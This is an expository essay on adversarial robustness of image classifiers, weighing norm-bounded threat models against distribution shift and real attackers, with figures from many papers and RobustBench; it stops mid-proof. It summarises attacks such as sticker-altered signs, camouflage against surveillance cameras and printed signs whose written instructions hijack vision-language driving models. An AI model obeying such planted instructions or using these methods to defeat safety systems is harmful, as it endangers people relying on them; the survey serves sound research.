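Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is robust to every change with a threat of at most 1. If a change δ alters the label, then δ points in an unsafe direction and has passed the point where the label changes, so its threat is above 1. The definition of threat therefore makes robustness at this threshold necessary, which a norm ball does not guarantee.

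The exact version requires knowing the true class regions, so the practical version estimates them from training data. For ImageNet, it uses 50 representative images from each of the other classes. It treats the direction from x to each image as unsafe and assumes that the label changes halfway to that image. Moving a quarter of the way towards one of these images then gives a threat of at least 0.5, and moving halfway gives at least 1.

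Muthukumar and colleagues tested this version on 5,000 photographs. They treated 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at various strengths, as safe changes, and replacing a photograph with one from another class as an unsafe change. A threshold of 1 admitted most of the corruptions and excluded the replacements. No L∞ threshold could do this, because many corruptions were as large in L∞ as the replacements.

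Complete replacement is an easy case, though, because the function is built from directions of that kind. Smaller changes of category are harder to detect. The threat of a change cannot exceed its L2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest representative image. For the alterations of size 30 that Gaziv and colleagues made, and a typical distance of 130, the limit is 30/65, or about 0.46. At a threshold of 1, the practical version would therefore allow those alterations unless a representative image lay within 60 of the original. Its allowed set still contains images of other classes, so robustness on that set is not necessary either.

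Muthukumar and colleagues also re-tested six robust ImageNet networks on changes that stayed within both an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a threat of 16/255, a far stricter threshold than 1. Every network scored higher than under the L∞ budget alone. The best network's score rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Some increase was inevitable, because the attacker had fewer changes to choose from. They also used an ordinary L∞ attack and then pulled its results back into the smaller set, and they acknowledge that an attack adapted to that set would often give lower scores. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the excluded changes altered the true label.

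## Norm robustness, noise and natural distribution shift

Some critics call a classifier robust if it stays accurate when ordinary conditions change, for example when fog sets in, a sensor adds noise or the photographs come from a new source. Gilmer and colleagues separate this aim from security, and criticise only defence papers that claim to stop attackers, not work on small changes that aims to improve generalisation. Without an attacker, the relevant measure is average accuracy on the new images rather than the worst case around each old one.

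Logically, the two kinds of robustness are nearly independent. A foggy or shifted photograph usually lies outside the norm ball around the original, so robustness inside the ball does not guarantee the right answer. A classifier can also have an error close to every image and still do well on new photographs, if few of them coincide with those errors. The dispute is therefore mostly about how trained networks behave.

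### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*. In that paper, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. To show this, they altered each training image slightly so that a network classified it as another class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels in this dataset look wrong to a person, but the new network still did well on ordinary test images, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

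Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks commented that this was a special case of a broader principle that models fail under changed conditions because they rely on superficial statistics of their training data. In their view, adversarial training only shifts a network's reliance to other superficial statistics. As evidence, they reported that adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

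Those figures are for a different corruption, a severe loss of contrast in CIFAR-10 images (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*). The argument still holds after this correction, because accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 76.6% in one network to 44.2% in the other. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of that gap, which grew from 8 points in the mildest fog to 32 in the most severe.

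Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that norm-bounded changes are "a very small subset" of the changes that models should withstand. They defended using them for the narrower purpose of finding out whether models rely on the same features as people. If a change that people cannot see alters a model's answer, the model must be using something that people don't.

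Norm robustness can be a useful probe even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for anything else. But the result is clear only when a network fails. A network that passes may still depend on patterns in ways that people do not, as Gilmer and Hendrycks inferred from the fog result. The reply did not address that result.

### Which frequencies adversarial training protects

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its large areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time, each with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate at each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network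 much more robust at the higher frequencies but less robust at the lowest. On images with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies. Random noise changes all frequencies equally, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of severity.

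| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (as in low light) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised the average by almost 4 points, but whether it helped overall depends on the method of averaging. Another standard measure divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate on the same corruption, then averages the ratios. By that measure, adversarial training did about 8% worse than ordinary training, because it made more errors on corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. For example, the error rate under brightness changes rose from 5% to 13%.

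Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily because natural images have most of their content at low ones. This explains the gains in robustness better than the losses. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is apparently not enough to protect against it.

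AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mix of image transformations, shows that accuracy can improve on noisy images without falling on foggy ones. It beat ordinary training on all but one of the corruptions, even though its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images and Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast transformations from the mix.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

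Random noise has a closer mathematical link to norm robustness than fog does. Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat:

1. Take a correctly classified image, and let d be its L2 distance from the boundary, which is also the distance to the nearest error.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has.
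3. The classifier makes an error if this number exceeds d. The probability of that is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical L2 size of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, about 24 times that distance. Nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the classifier's answer, whereas an attacker can put the whole change in the one direction that does.

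If every test image were like this one, the classifier would be 99% accurate in noise but have zero robust accuracy at the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Norm robustness is therefore not necessary for high accuracy in noise. For a linear classifier, it becomes necessary only when accuracy in noise is nearly perfect, because the nearest error is more than 0.5 away only if the error rate is below Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million.

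Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the distance to their nearest errors quite well. For example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when noise with a σ of 0.08 was added. The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An error of another class was much closer, at 0.024. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise would predict.

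Any classifier that is norm robust around most noisy copies must make very few errors in noise. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Making few errors in noise does not guarantee norm robustness, because a thinly scattered set of errors can lie close to almost every point while filling hardly any of the space.

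Robustness around the clean images alone does not guarantee this. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which filters out faint pixel values, scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences in noise, because they found that several published ImageNet defences that had only appeared to work because of gradient masking did not improve accuracy in noise. Poor accuracy in noise is a good reason to suspect a defence, but it does not show that the defence has failed, since the MNIST network also did poorly in noise despite being robust within its L∞ budget.

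On a simple artificial dataset, even ordinary test error limits norm robustness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used two classes of points on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, mostly in 500 dimensions. They proved that if any classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

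Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.10, although two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.4 apart. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Anyone who wants much more norm robustness on this dataset has to reduce the test error further.

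The geometry of MNIST, a dataset of real images, would allow a classifier to become far more norm robust without any improvement in test accuracy. The same team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a test error of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

### New photographs and video frames

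Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included unmodified photographs from new sources as well as existing pictures altered with noise or simulated fog. A model that is more accurate on ImageNet usually does better on a new test set too, so they measured "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score.

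On ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet test set with new photographs, effective robustness had almost no correlation with robustness to norm-bounded attacks (−0.05). This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because effective robustness varied little. Even the best of the more accurate models exceeded its expected accuracy by only about 2 points.

Norm robustness helped more with video, where Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of several neighbouring frames that look alike. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models exceeded their expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but were less accurate than their ordinarily trained counterparts by 8.5 and 0.7 points. They changed their answers less from frame to frame but started from lower accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one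 adversarially trained model exceeded its expected accuracy by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart.

Norm robustness is not sufficient for robustness to natural shifts, although it helps with some. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped with several kinds of shift, and not every large dataset did. At best, such training reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

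### Models trained on web images

Much larger gains came with models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class name that best fits it, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with norm-robust versions of it. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that fooled an earlier network, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes.

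| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet under L∞ attack (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 77.5% | 89.1% | 71.7% | 0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA fine-tuning | 74.9% | 19.8% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| CLIP with FARE fine-tuning | 70.8% | 23.7% | 80.2% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 91.3% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

The first row is strong evidence that norm robustness is not necessary for handling natural shifts. CLIP was about as accurate on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, yet the attack succeeded on every image.

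One objection is that CLIP may have seen such pictures before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that web datasets already contain images with fog, blur and noise like those in the standard corruption tests. They built six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and most models did much worse on these. But the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, so exposure to the test distortions cannot explain all of the progress. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design but different training data. Their error rates on moderately distorted images were between 13.2% and 25.8%, and the study concluded that careful selection of data matters more than quantity.

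TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. The more norm-robust version of each, shown in the table, lost most of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Both started from a version of CLIP that takes smaller images, but that version still scored 70.8% on ImageNet-A. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 22 vision-language models, also found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet-A and on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached.

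Norm robustness itself may be responsible for the loss. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) argues that making CLIP less sensitive to pixel-level changes also makes its image features less expressive. But the narrow training data probably account for much of the loss. A milder version of TeCoA raised accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1% but lowered it on ImageNet-A from 70.8% to 32.5%, as expected if the network had specialised in ImageNet. Similarly, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that another method's gains in norm robustness on ImageNet carried over only weakly to variants of ImageNet. Adversarial fine-tuning on captioned web images worked better.

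Wang and colleagues avoided the narrow data by training ΔCLIP adversarially from the start on a web dataset of about a billion images. ΔCLIP has the highest norm robustness in the table and is more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet-R, but it is 31 points behind on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training may not be the cause of that gap, since a CLIP model trained ordinarily on a different web dataset scored only 46.5% on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than CLIP, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinarily trained network of the same size and data, so they could not measure how much its norm robustness lowered its accuracy.

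## Norm-bounded attacks and real attackers

Whether norm robustness is necessary or sufficient for security depends on what attackers can do and what they would find easiest. The norm-ball game fixes this in advance, since the attacker starts with a random picture and can change it only within a small norm bound. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty defence papers, and looked for real attackers who would have to follow them.

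### What attackers are free to submit

They sort attackers by the inputs they may use.

| What the attacker may submit | Starting picture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that people can't detect even beside the original (indistinguishable) | Random | A licence plate that looks unchanged but that a traffic camera misreads |
| Any change that keeps the content | Random | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to escape a copyright filter |
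| Anything that looks normal to people (non-suspicious) | Attacker's choice | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a particular message or function | Attacker's choice | An image in a spam email that must still advertise the product |
| Anything at all | Attacker's choice | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from the original. They reject the licence plate, an example other researchers had proposed. A driver might want the plate to look normal if the police stop the car, but a misread plate at most sends the photograph to a human reviewer, who will read it correctly. Even the reviewer can't read a plate covered in mud. A less visible attack is often better for the attacker, because it is easier to deny and may last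 longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't manage one can still use a more visible change. People who stream boxing matches illegally already do this, because their viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border.

This is a strong argument against sufficiency but a weak one against necessity, because an attacker who can crop a video can also make tiny changes to it. A copyright filter therefore needs norm robustness, but this adds little security until easier attacks, such as cropping, stop working.

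### The stop sign

The most common example in the defence papers is a stop sign altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong, but a self-driving car no longer recognises it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars already have to cope with missing ones.

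The comparison somewhat understates the threat from subtle attacks. Any passing driver can report a fallen sign, while a slightly altered one might stay up for months. The ability to cope with missing signs also doesn't help a car that mistakes one speed limit for another. But the best-known sign attacks used conspicuous stickers, so they are not examples of subtle attacks.

Sticker attacks also work less well on real cars than on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks, however, worked every time against a particular function of a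 particular car.

One likely reason is that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works 90% of the time, the sign stays hidden on only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of approaches. Faking a sign is easier because one success is enough. With a 5% chance of success on each of 20 tries, the car registers the fake on 64% of approaches. Real video frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But Wang and colleagues found that accounting for the car's memory reduced the success rates of some hiding attacks from an apparent 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the whole model.

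A sign classifier can therefore do badly on a robustness test while the car that uses it resists the same attack. For that car and that attack, a robust classifier is not necessary for security.

### Attacking with unmodified pictures

In the test-set attack, the simplest that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. They suggest it as a check on any defence that claims to improve security, since every defence they surveyed makes some errors on ordinary pictures, and many make more than an undefended network does.

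If a classifier mislabels a share r of ordinary pictures, an attacker who tries such pictures at random needs 1/r tries on average to find an error. Mądry and colleagues report clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 95.2% for a network with standard training and 87.3% for one with adversarial training, so the attacker would need about 21 tries on average against the first and about 8 against the second.

| Training | Error rate on clean images | Average tries to the first error | Chance of an error within five tries |
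|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 21 | 22% |
| Adversarial | 12.7% | 8 | 49% |

If a website blocks an account after five attempts, adversarial training more than doubles this attacker's chance of success. The calculation assumes that any misclassification counts as a success. With ten classes, an attacker who needs one particular wrong label would need very roughly ten times as many tries.

People with no special training already attack classifiers this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Attackers can search even faster by using harmless changes, such as rotations and shifts. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) cites a result that the worst of ten random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72%. It concludes that defenders should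 worry first about internet trolls who try "all sorts of stupid things".

### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper. He argues that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases, and that it matters more for security whether errors are easy to find, whether other models share them, and whether they can be repeated.

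Goodfellow's example is the single-step attack from 2014. It produces one altered version of each picture, and most undefended networks misclassify these versions with very high probability. The altered versions together take up no volume, yet an attacker can find them immediately. In his lecture of the same summer, Goodfellow adds that if two models had the same volume of errors, he would prefer the one that is less confident when wrong and harder to reverse-engineer.

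Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates how often a classifier is wrong when an attacker finds a picture it misclassifies and then submits that picture repeatedly. If the classifier has an error rate of 2%, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error, and over 10,000 submissions the classifier is wrong 99.51% of the time. For Mądry and colleagues' two networks, the figures are about 99.8% with ordinary training and 99.9% with adversarial training. Both the extra errors that adversarial training causes and the robustness it adds make little difference to this attack.

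Robust accuracy takes the worst change to each image but averages over images the attacker did not choose, so by the same reasoning it is not a worst-case measure. The leading CIFAR-10 network fails on more than a quarter of test images under attack, and an attacker who can choose the image needs only one of them. A certificate has the same limitation unless it covers every image the attacker could start from.

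Goodfellow estimates that an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 would limit the repeating attacker to success on 5% of 10,000 submissions. This is too optimistic because his formula uses the average wait for the first mistake, and some attackers find one early and keep resubmitting it. Counting those attackers raises the figure to about 37%. Limiting it to 5% would require an error rate of roughly 1 in 100,000.

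Whether the number of errors matters depends largely on what happens to an attacker who fails. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder must fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. Each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate is a deterrent. In another, a propagandist wants to get a fake image past a detector. The propagandist can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one success, because the same image can then be reposted anywhere. If the face-recognition system is on sale, the intruder can also make many attempts without risking arrest, by testing a copy at home.

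Attackers may not need a copy of the model. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that models make consistent mistakes on some natural photographs, so an attacker can exploit these mistakes without computing any change to an image.

Goodfellow suggests a model that keeps changing after deployment. In his simplest version, the classifier stores every picture it receives and rejects repeats, which stops an attacker from reusing one misclassified picture. The attacker could alter the picture very slightly each time, so the defender would have to reject near-duplicates too. The defence also fails against someone who has collected many different misclassified pictures in advance, and Goodfellow offers it only as a demonstration.

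### How often an attacker is present

If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images, whether to use it depends on how many images come from attackers. One plot of this trade-off uses accuracy figures from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The paper's method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network's raw class scores differ between a clean image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, the defended network's accuracy was about 72% on clean images and 27.9% under L∞ attacks of up to 16/255, compared with 0.7% under attack for an undefended network.

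If attackers supply a share p of the images, a network's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

The plot shows this as a straight line for each network. The two lines cross at p = 7.1%, and the defended network is more accurate than the undefended one only above that share. The crossing point implies that the undefended network scored about 74.1% on clean images. The defence therefore loses about 2.1 points on clean images and gains 27.2 on attacked ones, and 2.1 / (2.1 + 27.2) is about 7%. Adversarial training without the penalty was not the best choice at any share.

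The same calculation for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks gives a threshold of about 15%, if the attack reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. These thresholds apply only if all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 7.1% threshold falls to about 0.8%. The thresholds also depend on attackers being equally common whichever network the defender chooses, although a weaker network may attract more of them, as Goodfellow acknowledges.

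Later work cast doubt on the 7.1%. Kannan and colleagues' attacks took at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran up to 1,000 steps against the released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Even if the undefended network scored zero under attack, attackers would then have to supply about 78% of the images for the defence to be worthwhile. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published results came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may add some robustness, but much less than the original paper claimed. The trade-off is still a sensible way to choose between networks, provided that accuracy under attack is measured with a strong attack.

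The share p must also include only attacks of the kind the defence resists. Kannan and colleagues themselves expected realistic attackers to use changes that norm balls describe poorly.

### Attacks seen in practice

The most direct evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports under "evasion" and six under "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial system that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system's results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples.

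The attackers had used simple methods. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that they used gradient calculations for any of these changes, but can't rule it out.

Their sample would tend to miss the attacks that norm robustness is meant to stop. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excludes any page the detector confidently passed as harmless. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they would likely miss changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that crude attacks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that subtle ones are absent.

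Real systems also run other checks before the classifier. Facebook's spam defences check for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before they classify the content of a post. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which check blocked them. Such checks make the test-set attack harder, because submitting many pictures quickly is itself suspicious.

Later papers mostly repeat the finding about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for systems that detect network intrusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but notes that they could search by random trial instead. With images too, an attacker who finds a small harmful change by trial and error still exploits a lack of norm robustness.

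The public examples from 2026 involve large, visible changes. In August, the security specialist Bill Swearingen showed a car covered in computer-generated patterns at the Def Con conference. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the car fooled surveillance cameras in a demonstration, and Swearingen says the patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms. Swearingen works outside a university and used a computer to search for a classifier's weaknesses, but he had no reason to keep the result inconspicuous. Schappert (2026) reports in *Fighting Flock* that other opponents of the cameras have tried physical barriers.

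Researchers have also misled driving models with printed signs containing written instructions. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the signs worked 81.8% of the time against one model that interprets both images and text. The tests used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, cautions that existing vehicles are not necessarily at risk. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports another laboratory result, that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

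### Where small changes do matter

Research on barely visible changes continues, often for the reasons that Gilmer and colleagues questioned. PCtipp's *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar* describes a new attack of this kind and suggests that a hacker could install code on an X-ray machine to cause false diagnoses. An attacker has more reason to keep the change small here than with the stop sign, because a doctor may look at the same image and notice a crude change. But someone who controls the machine may have easier options, such as substituting another patient's scan.

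Models that accept both pictures and text give attackers more opportunities to make small changes, since anyone who uploads an image file can set every pixel. The contest in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) asked entrants to mislead such models as they answered questions about road scenes. Its second phase used a hidden model, so attacks had to transfer to a model the entrants couldn't see.

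An attacker who uploads a picture to their own account doesn't need to hide the change from anyone. Concealment matters if the picture reaches the model through someone else, who might notice something odd. But that person has probably never seen the original, so the picture only has to look normal. Gilmer and colleagues call this requirement "non-suspicious", and it allows far more changes than a norm ball does.

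Image-protection tools fit the norm-bounded game better. An artist uses one to add faint changes to a picture before publishing it, hoping that image generators will learn less from it. The artist starts from a particular picture and wants the published version to look as much like it as possible. The artist may accept some visible texture, so the limit still depends on taste rather than a fixed norm. The roles are also reversed, because the "attacker" is protecting their own work, and robustness to small changes would help a developer train on it anyway.

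## The argument for solving the norm-bounded problem first

One can accept that real attackers seldom stay inside a norm ball and still think that researchers should solve the norm-bounded problem before attempting anything harder. The argument, which combines points from Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow and Fort, is that the norm-bounded problem is easier than the real one, that researchers can measure progress on it, and that solving it will help with the real one.

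Carlini and colleagues are mainly concerned with measurement. They concede that norm-bounded attacks are a "highly limited" model of real threats, but think a well-defined task helps people do "principled work towards building strong defenses". *Lecture 9* presents a more hopeful view of where the work leads, describing a norm-robust classifier as a possible first step towards a truly robust one. It also says that probably nobody can define the "correct" set of changes, which would be a reason to settle for a well-defined set. Even Muthukumar and colleagues, who want to replace norms, call them a natural starting point, because a norm is easy to compute and works the same way for every task.

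### A toy by design

The usual metric is a classifier's error rate on worst-case altered copies of the test images. It goes back to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who hoped that solutions would generalise beyond it. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, were complaining that researchers had optimised the metric itself and that the results did not generalise.

Goodfellow returned to the subject in a 2019 workshop talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples*. On a slide in *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tramèr paraphrases the message as "This was just a toy threat model" and adds that solving it won't magically make machine learning more secure. In the slide's heading, Tramèr asks whether norm robustness is an over-studied toy problem.

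Goodfellow still thought the work useful, but objected to treating it as the whole problem. In the research agenda of the same year, Goodfellow says that defences against small changes help a model cope when its data change, but that the eventual solution must handle both changed data and attackers who find one mistake and repeat it. Goodfellow also co-authored the paper by Carlini and colleagues that calls norm-bounded work "a useful exercise".

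### Is the small problem the easy one?

If the norm ball lies inside the set of changes that a real attacker can make, then any classifier that withstands the real attacker also withstands the norm-bounded one. In that sense, the norm-bounded problem can't be harder than the real one. But this holds only if both attackers have the same knowledge and access, and usually they don't. The norm-bounded attacker knows every parameter of the model and can set every pixel, whereas many real attackers have neither that knowledge nor that control.

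In a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini raises the possibility that progress has been slow because the field chose too hard a problem when it gave the attacker complete access. There is a good reason for that choice, since a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one. But it makes the norm-bounded problem harder in some respects than the practical problems it is meant to prepare researchers for. For example, a website that limits uploads and hides its model faces a wider range of changes, but its attackers know much less about which ones will work.

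### Progress since 2017

The history of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard gives some idea of how hard the exercise is. The 2019 figure below comes from an older copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website. All scores are for L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Year | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A network trained with extra unlabelled images | 59.53% |
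| 2023 | The leader at the time | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |

The share of images on which the attack succeeds has fallen from 56% to 26%, but progress has slowed. The log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy, is a fair way to compare gains at different levels. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% counts the same as going from 73% to 88%. Robust accuracy rose by 0.63 on this scale between 2017 and 2019, then by 0.65 over the next five years. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 88% by 2024. Carlini did a similar projection in the talk, got about 90%, and concluded that the field had "plateaued".

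That word is a little harsh for 2020 to 2024, but it fits the period since, because the 2024 network still leads. The remaining gap is also smaller than it looks, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked images. The leading network is about four-fifths of the way to that score.

The leading network needed a lot of data and computation to get there. According to RobustBench, it trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself supplies 50,000 training photographs. The search for attacks also makes each training step take several times as much computation as usual. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that relate robust accuracy to the size of the network and the quantity and quality of the data. The team also found that earlier leaders had used more computation than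 their robustness required. Part of the 2024 gain came from correcting this inefficiency, which can only be done once. The laws predict that robust accuracy will grow slowly and level off near 90%, and that scale alone is not a practical way to get far beyond the present score.

Scores are lower on other datasets. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes, and the top model on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, scores 42.66%. On ImageNet, the best leaderboard score in mid-2024 was about 59.6%, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half of CIFAR-10's.

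Carlini's *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* compared the field with image generation in 2019. Image generators had improved greatly between 2014 and 2017, while research on attacks and defences had started with altered handwritten digits in 2013 and was still using them six years later. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people judge a generator by its typical pictures and a defence by its worst failure. But researchers should be able to solve a toy problem, and they have not solved the norm-bounded one after more than ten years.

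### Why exact measurement is hard

Nobody can exactly compute the quantity in question for a large network, which complicates the case for measurement. Carlini and colleagues call the calculation "usually intractable". It is NP-hard, meaning that a fast exact method would also solve a large family of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

One can see why by building a network whose robustness encodes such a puzzle. Take n variables, each true or false, and m conditions of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The puzzle is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Let the network's input be n numbers, one for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The attacker starts where every number is ½ and has an L∞ budget of ½, and so can reach any combination of values between 0 and 1. The network needs only one layer of the usual units,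 which output max(0, z) for some weighted sum z:

1. For each condition, let s be the sum of its three parts, counting x for "true" and 1 − x for "false". Compute 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The result is 1 if s is at least 1, and less otherwise.
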